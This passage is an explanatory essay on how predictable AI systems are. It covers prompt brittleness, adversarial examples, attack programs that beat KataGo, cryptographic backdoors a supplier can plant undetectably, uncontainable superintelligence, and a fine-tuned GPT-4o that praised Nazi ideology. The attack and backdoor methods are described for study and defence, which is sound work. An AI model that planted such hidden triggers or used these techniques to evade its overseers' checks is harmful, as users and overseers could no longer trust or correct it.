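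A tester can't rely on a model's size to predict its robustness. Padding lowered the score of Qwen3-4B by about 7 points, that of the larger Qwen3-8B by more than 16, and that of Qwen3-32B, the largest of the three, by about 5. Rabanser and colleagues also saw no systematic relation between a task's difficulty and robustness, although Zhou and colleagues found that difficulty is useful for predicting whether a model will answer correctly.

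The effects of separate changes to a prompt don't simply add up. When Romanou and colleagues made two changes to the same prompt for Qwen3-8B, some pairs lowered its accuracy by as much as 45%, far more than either change did alone. The result also depended on which change they made first. The effect of typing errors was easier to predict, since accuracy fell fairly steadily as their number rose. Extra quotation marks did little harm in small numbers but caused sharper drops as more were added.

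*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) reviews earlier research and describes the worst prompts for a model as often unpredictable. It also cites a finding that models tend to be more confident in answers that stay the same when the prompt is reworded. Low confidence may therefore give some warning that rewording the prompt would change the answer.

Brittlebench offers a way to measure how much brittleness limits prediction. Let $p_i$ be the share of versions of question $i$ that a model answers correctly, and let $A$ be its overall accuracy. Romanou and colleagues define the brittleness score as the share of the variation in correctness that occurs between versions of the same question. For one model on one test, this is

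$$\Pi = \frac{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}{A(1-A)}$$

Suppose two models are each 80% accurate. One always answers the same 80 out of 100 questions correctly, so $\Pi$ is 0. The other correctly answers 80% of the versions of each question, so $\Pi$ is 1.

The same formula applies to a forecaster predicting whether the model will answer correctly. If she knows only the overall accuracy, her best expected Brier score is $A(1-A)$. If she also knows $p_i$ for every question, but not which version the model will receive, her best expected score is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$. So $\Pi$ is the share of her expected error that remains when she knows every $p_i$ but not the wording. $\Pi$ was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

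Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so their scores also include chance variation between runs. They therefore treat the scores as upper limits on brittleness. Chance variation also makes the forecaster's task harder, so she can't discount it. But like the clerks who know about red ink, she could do better if she saw the wording and knew how it affected the model.

### Hornischer's argument

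Some instability may be unavoidable. In *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, Hornischer (2025) proves that four attractive principles about trustworthy systems can't all hold unless the trustworthy behaviour is trivial.

Suppose a machine reads a picture as a 2, and we change the pixels a little at a time until the picture shows a clear 7, with every picture along the way looking like something a person might write. Suppose also that we trust the reading "2" only if it is robust, meaning that whenever the machine reads a picture as a 2, it also reads every picture within a fixed distance as a 2. The second picture is within that distance of the first, so the machine must read it as a 2. The same reasoning applies to each picture after that, up to the 7. A machine that meets this standard must therefore read either all of the pictures as a 2 or none of them.

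This version assumes a fixed distance and an unbroken path between the pictures. The general proof needs neither. It uses some basic logic and leaves open what counts as a similar input (for a language model, it might be a prompt with the same meaning). The four principles are:

1. If a system robustly shows a behaviour on an input, it shows that behaviour on that input.
2. Trustworthy behaviour is robust. If the system shows it on an input, it also shows it on all similar inputs.
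3. If there is any input on which the system doesn't show a trustworthy behaviour, there is some input on which it robustly doesn't show it. A machine with a trustworthy reading of "2" should, for instance, robustly not read a completely black picture as a 2.
4. If a behaviour is trustworthy, so is the system's resistance to tricks that would produce it. On any input, resistance means that the system either already shows the behaviour or robustly doesn't.

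Now suppose there is a borderline picture, one that the machine doesn't read as a 2 although it reads a similar picture as a 2. Resistance fails on this picture. Resistance is a trustworthy behaviour by principle 4, so by principle 3 it must robustly fail on some picture, P. It then fails on every picture similar to P and, by principle 1, on P itself. But resistance can fail only on pictures that the machine doesn't read as a 2, so the machine doesn't read P or any similar picture as a 2. It therefore robustly doesn't read P as a 2, as resistance requires, which contradicts the claim that resistance fails on P.

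This contradiction rules out borderline pictures. Together with principle 2, it means that for any picture, the machine reads either all the pictures similar to it as a 2 or none of them. The proof adapts Fitch's paradox, a puzzle from the philosophy of knowledge in which assuming that every truth can be known leads to the conclusion that every truth is already known.

Hornischer considers three ways to make "robust" precise. If it means stability within a fixed distance, all four principles hold, so robust behaviour is trivial. That's harmless if a wide gap separates the classes, but in many tasks one class changes gradually into another. If each input can have its own margin, however small, principle 3 fails and the result no longer follows. But this standard is too weak, because a typical network's output changes smoothly with the pixels. A program that reports a stop sign whenever the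 network's probability exceeds 90% will therefore always have some tiny margin, however badly the network was trained. The third option requires stability on most similar inputs, with more weight on closer ones. Hornischer calls this a promising start but leaves open whether it's satisfactory.

The first principle seems hard to deny, but someone could reasonably reject the second, because even a trustworthy person reading handwritten digits has to switch her answer somewhere between a clear 2 and a clear 7. The theorem is perhaps best understood as a reason not to demand the same margin of safety everywhere.

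A brittle system can still be largely predictable. A thermostat that switches the heating on below 19.5 degrees responds differently to 19.49 and 19.51, so it isn't robust near that point. A resident with an exact thermometer can still predict it perfectly. If her thermometer can be wrong by 0.1 degrees, she will be unsure only when it shows between 19.4 and 19.6. Systems that have to divide a continuous range of inputs will have similar zones, where a forecaster with slightly imprecise information can go wrong. How much this matters depends on how many real cases fall in those zones.

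The theorem doesn't make the failures in Brittlebench unavoidable either. It implies that some similar inputs will get different answers, but those inputs don't have to be a question and a misspelt copy of it.

Engineers can also influence where the line falls. If the sorting machine can pass doubtful letters to a clerk, at some point a tiny smudge will still change its output from "2" to "ask a clerk". The clerk then spends a few seconds on the letter, which without this option could have gone to the wrong town.

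### Working everywhere or knowing where it works

A developer with limited time may have to choose between making a system work in more conditions and finding out where it fails so that people can avoid using it there. Suppose one machine sorts all of 10,000 letters and gets 99% right, with no pattern to its 100 errors. Another passes 1,000 letters to clerks and gets 99.9% of the remaining 9,000 right, so it makes 9 errors. If the clerks make no mistakes, the second machine avoids 91 errors, but 1,000 letters have to be read by hand. That's worthwhile if avoiding one error is worth more than about 11 readings. It might not be for letters, but it almost certainly would be for doses of medicine.

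Rabanser and colleagues prefer a system whose failures people can anticipate to one that fails less often but unpredictably. They note that aviation and nuclear power often use safe modes when uncertainty is too high. In their view, an agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person checks its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

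This preference makes sense only if the expected failures aren't too common and there's a safe alternative. A car that can't drive in fog isn't much use in a city with fog every morning. If fog comes down while the car is on a motorway, stopping could also be more dangerous than driving on. In such cases, the car has to work in fog, at least well enough to reach a safe place.

Military users often can't choose the conditions they operate in. Browne and Bailey point out that a system can pass a field demonstration and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They therefore want tests across many more scenarios, including deliberate attempts to make the system fail. Once testers find a failure, the developers can fix it or tell the operators which conditions to avoid.

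Robustness and predictability can still conflict after the tests. If engineers retrain the third office's machine to read red ink, it may begin to misread some letters in blue. The clerks' rule about red ink is then out of date, and until they discover the new weakness, they may find the machine harder to predict even if its average accuracy has improved. On the other hand, a robust system's past results are a better guide to its performance in new conditions, so testers need fewer results to predict it well.

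Confining a general-purpose chatbot is much harder than keeping a car out of fog, because users can type anything and have no forecast of which prompts will cause trouble. An operator could instead change the prompts. Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrases by a language model may do little harm because they put questions into more standard language, which could make them easier to answer. If so, having a program reword each question first might prevent some errors. The pharmacy chain could try this, but it would have to make sure that the program never dropped a detail such as the child's age.

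## Adversarial attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine misreads it. The usual definition requires that the change is small and that a person would still give the right answer. For example, a fraudster who wants a letter to go to the wrong town could try small changes to the address on his own sorting machine until it misreads one, and then post that version. Hornischer mentions a well-known case in which a small sticker on a stop sign can make AI models classify it as a speed limit sign.

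### A thousand small changes

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one has 1,000 inputs, each the brightness of a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. It reads a picture as a 3 if the score is above zero and as a 7 if it's below. One picture of a 3 scores 0.6. An attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by only 0.001, but they all push in the same direction:

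$$1{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 1.0$$

The score falls to −0.4 and the classifier reads a 7, though no single pixel has changed noticeably.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel gets lighter or darker, the score typically moves by about $\sqrt{1{,}000} \times 0.1 \times 0.01$, or 0.03. A tester who adds random noise will almost never see the error. The gap widens as pictures get larger, because the attacker's shift grows with the number of pixels, while the random shift grows only with the square root of that number. With a million pixels, the deliberate change moves the score about 1,000 times as far as the random one.

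This argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which tested it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. The attack raised the error rate to 99%. It changed each pixel by a quarter of the full range, but people can still easily read the altered digits because the originals are almost purely black and white.

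### Deep networks

A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, because the effect of one pixel depends on the others. But the calculus used in training can also show how the loss responds to each pixel. Training changes the parameters to lower the loss, whereas an attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the picture to raise it:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L\big)$$

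Here $x$ is the picture, $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed per pixel, and the sign determines whether each pixel gets lighter or darker. For a linear classifier with two classes, this is the most harmful change possible within the limit. For a deep network it's only an approximation, because the slopes change as the picture changes. But in Goodfellow and colleagues' tests, a deep network still misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

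Later attacks take many small steps and recalculate the slopes after each one. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes a standard network that classified 94.78% of small colour photographs correctly. The network classified none correctly when an attacker could change each colour value by about 3% of its range.

Adversarial training adds attacked pictures to the training data. It lowered the digit reader's error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 91%, as expected, since the effects of random changes to many pixels tend to cancel out.

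### Explanations

Early explanations blamed overfitting and the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues instead argued that networks are too close to linear, so small changes add up, as in the example with 1,000 pixels. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions, with a different linear rule in each. The paper found that a picture and its attacked version lie in different regions, and that networks are less linear in the attacker's direction than in a random one. This counts against the idea that a network is linear all around a picture. But the attack may not need the network to be that linear, because the slopes can change many times and still mostly keep their signs.

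In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues offered a different explanation, which Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) summarise in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*. Ilyas's team argued that networks rely on patterns that people can't see but that help to classify pictures, including pictures from other collections. For example, a faint texture might be more common in photographs of cats. An attacker who adds that texture to a photograph of a dog is changing real evidence, though a person sees only the dog. In one experiment, the team trained a network on pictures altered by an attack towards the wrong class and labelled with that class. To a person, these were dogs labelled as cats, yet the network learned to classify ordinary pictures. On this account, an owner who expects the machine to struggle only with pictures that people find hard will predict its mistakes badly.

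Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that no explanation of adversarial examples is widely accepted. Their own explanation is based on how networks store information. A layer with 20 numbers can represent 100 patterns if only a few are present at a time, but the patterns then have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. Suppose the pattern for "whiskers" overlaps by a tenth with each of 50 other patterns. If one of them is weakly present, at a strength of 0.2, it adds a harmless 0.02 to the whiskers signal. An attacker who makes all 50 weakly present adds 1.0, as much as real whiskers would. Gorton and Lewis suggest that ordinary training keeps this interference low on average, while an attacker looks for the worst case.

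In small artificial networks, more overlap made attacks more effective, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. In a real image classifier, only the effect of adversarial training could be tested, and only with an indirect measure of overlap.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the overlaps between features in small networks to calculate which change to the input should do the most harm. A standard attack found changes that pointed in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 is identical and random changes score about 0. If anyone could do this calculation for large networks, their owners could predict where attacks would succeed. Stevinson and colleagues present superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, so it may complement the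 older explanations.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tries to connect superposition with Ilyas and colleagues' account. Elimadi trained a small network to reproduce 30 strong inputs and 70 weak ones, with the weak ones standing for the patterns people can't see. After adversarial training, the network ignored exactly the 70 weak ones. But the attack could make changes several times larger than any weak input, so retaining them would have been of little use to the network.

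Salvatore and colleagues instead look at all the pictures that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence. For the standard network above, whose pictures consist of 3,072 numbers, the pictures it confidently called cats varied in about 3,060 independent directions, while real photographs of a class varied in only about 10. The more directions a set varies in, the closer it usually comes to a random point. If the set of "cats" fills picture space as smoke fills a room, every photograph of a dog has a "cat" nearby. Across 18 networks, the sets of the more robust ones varied in fewer directions, though still far more than real photographs. The count depends on the method, and another method gave only a lower limit of 500 directions. The pattern across networks is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that reducing the number of directions would stop the attacks.

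### The attacker as the better predictor

A designed attack succeeds because the attacker predicts the machine's behaviour better than its owner does. Suppose the sorting office gives every letter a 99% chance of being read correctly. The fraudster has already seen an identical frozen machine misread his letter, so he gives it a 0% chance. When the office's machine misreads the letter too, his Brier score is 0 and the office's is 0.98, where lower is better.

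An attacker can succeed even if he is worse than the office at predicting how the machine will read ordinary mail and has no idea how it works. The office has to predict how the machine will read every letter that arrives, but the attacker chooses which letter to send and needs to be right only about that one.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes an attack that explicitly predicts the errors of a model trained to continue records of chess games. For each legal move it could make, the attacking program calculates the probability that the model will reply with an illegal move. It then plays the move with the highest probability of an illegal reply. The paper compares this with an opponent who plays random legal moves, which may cause errors without predicting them.

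Some attackers rely on luck. For example, someone might mail thousands of smudged letters without predicting which ones a sorting machine will misread. But if the machine doesn't change and has no random element, the attacker can then reliably predict that an exact copy of any input that fooled it will fool it again.

The office could run the fraudster's search itself and learn about his letter too, but it would have to search for every letter any fraudster might send.

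### Average and worst case

Rare failures barely affect an average score, as with the fatal car crashes, but an attacker can make them common. Suppose a certain pattern of dots makes the machine misread a letter, and one letter in ten million has that pattern by accident. If the fraudster prints the dots on 1,000 letters, the machine will misread all 1,000. Its average accuracy on ordinary mail is almost useless for predicting how it will read those letters, because the fraudster didn't pick them at random from ordinary mail.

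The two quantities look like this:

$$\text{average: } \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(x)\big] \qquad\qquad \text{under attack: } \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta)\Big]$$

Here $\ell$ is 1 if the model makes an error and 0 if it doesn't, and $\delta$ is a change no larger than $\epsilon$. The right-hand formula also averages over images, but with the worst permitted change made to each. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the robust accuracy, the share of images that no permitted change can make the model misclassify. The model's owner has to report this separately and state which changes are permitted, because it can't be calculated from the average error on unaltered images.

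Robust accuracy is hard to measure because, as Salvatore and colleagues point out, nobody can try every permitted change. Testers instead run the strongest attacks they know, and an image that withstands those may still be misclassified under a new one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit and can make a system look more robust than it is, whereas measured unpredictability can make a system look less predictable than it is.

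Deliberately searching for failures can reveal ones that normal testing would miss. Williams and Yampolskiy describe work by Uesato and colleagues in which a learning program trained against deliberate disturbances instead of random ones, which exposed failures it would otherwise have been extremely unlikely to meet. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) compares deliberate and random removal of some of a program's options in simplified poker games. The attacker's advantage over random removal was a factor of 2.2 in a game with 50 states and 4.8 in one with 5,531. These are small games from a single family, but the result fits the arithmetic of the linear classifier, where larger inputs favoured the attacker.

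### Beating superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture the opponent's stones by surrounding them. The program KataGo plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it.

Wang and colleagues' first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the rules used for computer Go. The attacker won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo played without looking ahead. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing until it was safe, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

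They trained a second attacker against this version. It led KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. The attacker also beat the original KataGo in 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, enough to play much better than the best humans. With ten million steps, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker played Go poorly enough to lose to amateurs.

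The attacker chose its moves by running KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before it lost the ring. Against two other strong programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, the attacker still predicted KataGo's replies rather than theirs, and it won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games.

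A less exact prediction, that the programs would misjudge a ring of stones, carried over better from one program to another. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and learned to set the trap without a computer, though he couldn't have predicted every move. He won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot and could also beat Leela Zero with the same idea.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon won almost no games, but after further training it won 47% of games against a new version at 4,096 steps. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences against newly trained attackers. The first continued the same training, the second alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds,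 and the third replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer.

| Defence | Search steps per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on more positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attackers in the table used some kind of ring. Another attacker won 91% of games at 512 steps with a new trick that led the December 2023 version to give away two stones needlessly.

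The defences did make attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, an account by the research institute FAR.AI, the 65% in the first row fell to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 steps. One new attacker beat the program from the nine rounds in 81% of games at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096. But each defence mostly protected against attacks already used against it. Tseng and colleagues note that the different rings look much alike to people, who can easily defend against all of them, whereas the programs' training on one ring didn't carry over to the next.

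The newest version that Tseng and colleagues tested is from May 2024, so later ones may be less vulnerable. The attackers could also practise without limit against a frozen copy of the program. The researchers suggest that a program might be harder to beat if it kept updating while attackers practised.

### Flaws that nobody can find

KataGo's weakness with rings was unintended, but a dishonest supplier could plant a flaw in a model deliberately. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that such a flaw can be practically impossible to find.

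Their simpler method uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The supplier adds a step that checks faint details of the input for a valid signature and changes the answer if it finds one. Testing won't reveal the extra step, because a tester without the key has practically no chance of producing a valid signature. But someone who reads the program could notice it.

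The stronger method works for certain simple networks in which one layer keeps the random values it started with. For that layer, the supplier chooses values that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Even someone with the complete network and all its training data couldn't tell it from a network without the pattern in any practical amount of time, unless they could solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard. With the key, the supplier can change the network's answer to any input by altering the input slightly.

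An inspector who has the whole model, including its parameters, can predict its answer to any given letter by running it. But she can't work out which slightly altered letters it will misread, though the supplier can. The proof for this method doesn't cover the much larger networks in common use, and like most modern cryptography, it rests on an unproven assumption about the hard problem. But it rules out the general claim that anyone who can read an entire model can, with enough skill, find what is wrong with it.

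### Randomness as a defence

If attacks depend on predicting an AI system's behavior, its owner might want it to be less predictable. A rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses rock will lose to anyone who notices, but one who chooses each move at random with equal probability will break even on average against any opponent, even one who knows her strategy.

*FlyAI* (Matthies, Schlonsak et al., 2024) argues that less predictable AI is safer. The study used the movements of a live fly in a box to vary the moves of a program that plays Gobang, a five-in-a-row board game. It reports that the fly-driven version outperformed people, the ordinary program and a version with conventional random noise. This is weak evidence about security, because doing well against ordinary opponents doesn't show that a program can resist an opponent trained to beat it.

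In Go, unlike in rock-paper-scissors, both players can see everything and they move in turn, so a perfect player could publish all her replies in advance and still not lose from a fair starting position. KataGo was vulnerable because its moves were bad as well as predictable. Randomizing its moves might make it fall into the trap less often, but it would still misjudge rings of stones.

Adding noise to a classifier's input often does little to stop an attack. In the example with 1,000 pixels, random changes of 0.01 move the score by about 0.03, far too little to undo the attacker's shift of 1.0. Noise about 30 times larger would match that shift, but it would also disturb the scores of many inputs that nobody has tampered with. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact noise, because he can predict that it will mostly cancel out.

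Choosing at random between different networks can work better. Suppose an office has ten networks and randomly picks one to read each letter, and the fraudster has designed his letter to fool one of them. His chance of success depends on how often the letter also fools the others. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial networks, that rate ranged from 5% to 98%, depending on how similarly the networks arranged their patterns. His letter would then succeed about 15% of the time at the lowest rate and 98% at the highest. Networks trained on similar data tend to develop similar arrangements, so ten copies from the same supplier might offer little protection. He could also design a letter to fool as many of the ten as possible.

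Even a 15% chance of success per letter is enough for a fraudster who can keep trying. If he posts 20 letters, there is about a 96% chance that at least one will succeed. Randomness is therefore most useful when a failed attempt is expensive or gets the attacker caught.

Noise can also help when nothing is kept secret. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and takes the most common answer. If that answer leads by a large enough margin, the method guarantees, with high probability, that no change to the picture below a certain size would alter it. The noise makes the final answer more predictable for both the system's owner and an attacker.

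An owner can make software unpredictable to attackers without making it unpredictable to herself. If the software records the seed it uses for each letter, the office can reproduce any reading afterwards and investigate errors. The office then has to protect the seeds. Matthies and colleagues mention a man who installed malicious software on an American lottery machine in 2010 to obtain its random numbers, and won millions of dollars.

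## Systems more capable than whoever predicts them

The program that captured KataGo's rings of stones was weak enough at Go to lose to amateurs, but it predicted the superhuman KataGo's replies well enough to win. This seems to conflict with the common view that nobody can foresee what someone much cleverer will do. Yampolskiy presents that view as proven.

By unpredictability he means that people can't predict a system's specific actions precisely and consistently, even if they know its final goals. He argues that this is unavoidable with a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person. The argument runs by contradiction:

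1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. Anyone who can predict its decisions can make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as it is.
4. A superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.

The first three steps make the person as smart as the superintelligence. The fourth rules that out, so the supposition must be false.

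### Testing the premises

Premise 2 is true in a narrow sense, since someone who knows a chess program's next move can play that move herself. But she may be unable to find the move on her own and know it only from running a copy of the program, as KataGo's opponent did with KataGo's network. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI safety, makes nearly the same claim as Yampolskiy but adds the condition that the predictor has no help from a machine. A reader points out in a comment under the entry that people could also work through the calculations of the chess machine Deep Blue on paper. That would take far longer than a lifetime, so the claim is about unaided people with limited time.

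Copying is also a problem for premise 3. A student who copies her neighbour's exam answers gives the same answers without being as good at physics. Yampolskiy could reply that being "smart" is just making good decisions, by whatever method. A person with a copy of the superintelligence would then be as smart as it is, but this wouldn't contradict premise 4, which compares the system with unaided people.

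The supposition in premise 1 also has to cover every decision. Someone who correctly predicts 95 decisions out of 100 hasn't matched the system, so the proof doesn't rule out that level of accuracy. At most it shows that she will fail to predict some decisions, and those could be the ones she cares about least.

Premise 4 treats intelligence as a single scale. The Go expert who learned to trap KataGo would have lost an ordinary game to it, but he judged rings of stones better than it did. No system could meet a stricter definition that required a superintelligence to beat people at everything, because many people already play noughts and crosses perfectly and so can't be beaten at it.

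Yampolskiy's conclusion is more modest than the word "proof" suggests. He allows that statistical prediction can do better than chance, and that people may be able to predict an overall outcome without knowing the steps. *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017) describes a statistical model that gives a probability to every move a human chess player could make, using only the values that strong chess programs assign to the moves and a few numbers describing the player's skill. An expanded version made much sharper forecasts, but it gave almost no chance to some moves that people then played.

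Yampolskiy also concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. That may be true for other reasons, but it doesn't follow from the proof, which is about predicting exact actions. If a chess program's code checks every move against the rules before playing it, an engineer can be confident that it will never move a bishop like a knight, even without knowing which move it will choose.

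### Vingean uncertainty

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." (This is slightly too strong. A novelist can spend a month on a reply that her detective gives in a second, though she can't give him an idea that she could never have.)

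Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, named after Vernor Vinge, describes how an observer becomes less sure what a program will do next and more sure of the outcome as the program gets better at a task. Suppose a club player faces Deep Blue in a position where it has 20 legal moves. If she has no idea which it will choose, she can give each a 5% chance, but she may still be 99% sure that she will lose.

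To show that these beliefs are separate, Arbital describes another, hypothetical opponent, RandomBlue, which draws each move at random from the probabilities the club player would have given for Deep Blue. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but she expects to beat RandomBlue. An observer with unlimited computing power could calculate where every sequence of moves leads and would not face this puzzle. The club player can't, so she learns something about a move from Deep Blue's choosing it. If Deep Blue plays a move she thought unlikely, she should expect to lose sooner, because it has probably seen something she missed, whereas she should think the same move a blunder if RandomBlue plays it.

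The example also counts against a rule of thumb in Yampolskiy's paper, that surprise grows with the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the system. RandomBlue plays much worse than Deep Blue, but its moves are just as hard for her to guess.

Confidence about the outcome depends on conditions staying familiar. KataGo's record against people made it almost certain to win its next game, but that confidence no longer held once it faced an opponent trained to beat it. Arbital notes that uncertainty about the moves may also disappear in a very simple, closed domain where people already know the best play.

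### Strategies nobody would recognise

The club player at least has a list of legal moves, but outside games there may be no such list. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls a system cognitively uncontainable when people can't effectively imagine or search through its options within some domain, so that it can do things they hadn't thought of.

There is also a strong form, which Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* illustrates with an eleventh-century household trying to cool its home. The family might understand a plan to run cold river water over the walls. But if a visitor showed them a sketch of an air conditioner, they wouldn't recognise it as a solution, because they wouldn't know the physics that makes it work. Like the club player, they could still have predicted the result, a cooler house, without predicting the method, if they had good reason to trust the visitor's skill.

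One argument for expecting this from advanced AI is that people know little about some domains, such as human psychology, where newly discovered ways to influence people have often been surprising. Another is that people in the tenth century couldn't have anticipated the twentieth. But some domains are well understood, and even an arbitrarily clever agent shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry. LessWrong's *Strong uncontainability* concludes that no agent can be uncontainable in every domain, because anyone can contain it at noughts and crosses, provided it has no human opponent to manipulate.

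A program doesn't have to be more intelligent than people to surprise them. According to a passage from Arbital that Yampolskiy quotes, it could be less competent than they are overall but search a part of the possibilities that they find hard to search.

### What Bostrom and Nielsen expected to stay predictable

Vinge wrote in 1993 that science fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to imagine a world with superhuman machines. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organised an online debate about this idea, recorded in Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Yampolskiy quotes two of the replies at length.

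The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that a future with superintelligence would be unpredictable. He expected a superintelligence to colonise space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, he thought people could use economics to predict some of their behaviour. He also suggested that people might predict much more by considering the values of a superintelligence's makers. It would have the technology to arrange the world as it liked, and its makers could influence what it liked. Forecasters could therefore list the values that its most influential makers might plausibly hold, and expect the world to settle into a state that maximises one of those values.

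This last suggestion works only if the system has the values its makers intended. The developers who fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code didn't intend it to praise Nazi ideology, and a list of their values wouldn't have helped anyone predict that it would.

The physicist Michael Nielsen was more cautious. He accepted that predictions might become much less reliable, but thought people could still rule out some possibilities, such as those that the laws of physics forbid. Such exclusions hold whatever a system's goals are and however clever it is, but they leave a great deal open. For example, knowing that a delivery robot can't travel faster than light barely helps anyone predict which house it will go to.

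### Prediction from goals

To predict an outcome from a system's goal, a forecaster has to know the goal and expect the system to pursue it competently. Deep Blue's programmers had good evidence of its goal and its competence. A chess beginner also wants to win, but that alone is not a good reason to predict that she will.

Someone who knows only that a system is competent can still make some rough predictions about it. In an example from Arbital, people find a huge alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables. They might infer that somebody clever built it to move energy efficiently, without knowing what the energy was for. Energy is useful for almost any purpose, and Yampolskiy thinks that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same intermediate goals. If so, a forecaster could predict that an unfamiliar system will try to acquire resources, but not how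 it will get them or what it will eventually do with them.

More often, people infer a system's goal from its past behaviour. But the same behaviour can fit more than one goal, just as the robot's training scenes fitted both a network that brakes for anything red and one that brakes for anything octagonal.

### What a record of behaviour can rule out

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculated how much an observer can predict from such a record. They made assumptions that favour the observer. The AI acts as if it had a world model, a set of rules about what causes what. This model is right about the effects of every available decision in the setting where she has watched the AI. The AI always takes the best decision according to its model, and she can measure what it is trying to maximise. But she doesn't know the model itself, and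 several models may fit everything she has seen.

Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, and nobody can see which type a patient is.

| Patient type | Blood pressure | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Higher | Fails | Works |
| 2 | Lower | Fails | Works |
| 3 | Lower | Works | Fails |
| 4 | Higher | Works | Works |
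| 5 | Lower | Fails | Fails |

B works for 60% of patients and A for 40%, so the AI chooses B. Now suppose everyone starts taking another drug that moves them to the higher blood pressure. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, who were already there. But nobody has seen how either treatment works for the other 60% of patients at that pressure, so two different models can both fit the whole record. If the AI's model has B working for all of these patients and A for none, the AI predicts that B will succeed in 100% of cases and A in 20%. If its model has the reverse, the AI predicts 40% for B and 80% for A, and it will switch to A.

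In an example like this, the smallest advantage that the AI could expect from B is

$$\Delta_{\min} = b - a - (1 - q)$$

Here $q$ is the share of patients who already had the higher pressure, $b$ is the share of all patients who had it and recovered under B, and $a$ is the same share under A. The values above give $0.4 - 0.2 - 0.6 = -0.4$, which is below zero, so the observer can't rule out A. Reversing the treatments gives −0.8, so she can't rule out B either. If 90% of patients had already had the higher pressure, with $b = 0.6$ and $a = 0.3$, the result would be 0.2, and she could be certain that the AI wouldn't choose A.

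Bellot and colleagues call an AI weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if she can rule out all but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the excluded decision is the dangerous one.

Records from several settings narrow the range. But if the AI learns only that something about the patients' blood pressure has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever her records contain. In one variation, the AI's probabilities can be slightly wrong, and the limit falls from −0.4 to −0.55. In another, the AI pursues its own idea of health, which matches the official measure in at least 90% of cases where that measure indicates a patient is healthy, and the limit is −0.64. The record is useless if the observer knows nothing about how the AI's goal relates to the official one.

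Some of an AI's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour, even under the original assumptions. Bellot and colleagues prove that no record of behaviour can show whether an AI's own model represents its decisions as fair, meaning that changing a person's sex or race would not have changed the outcome.

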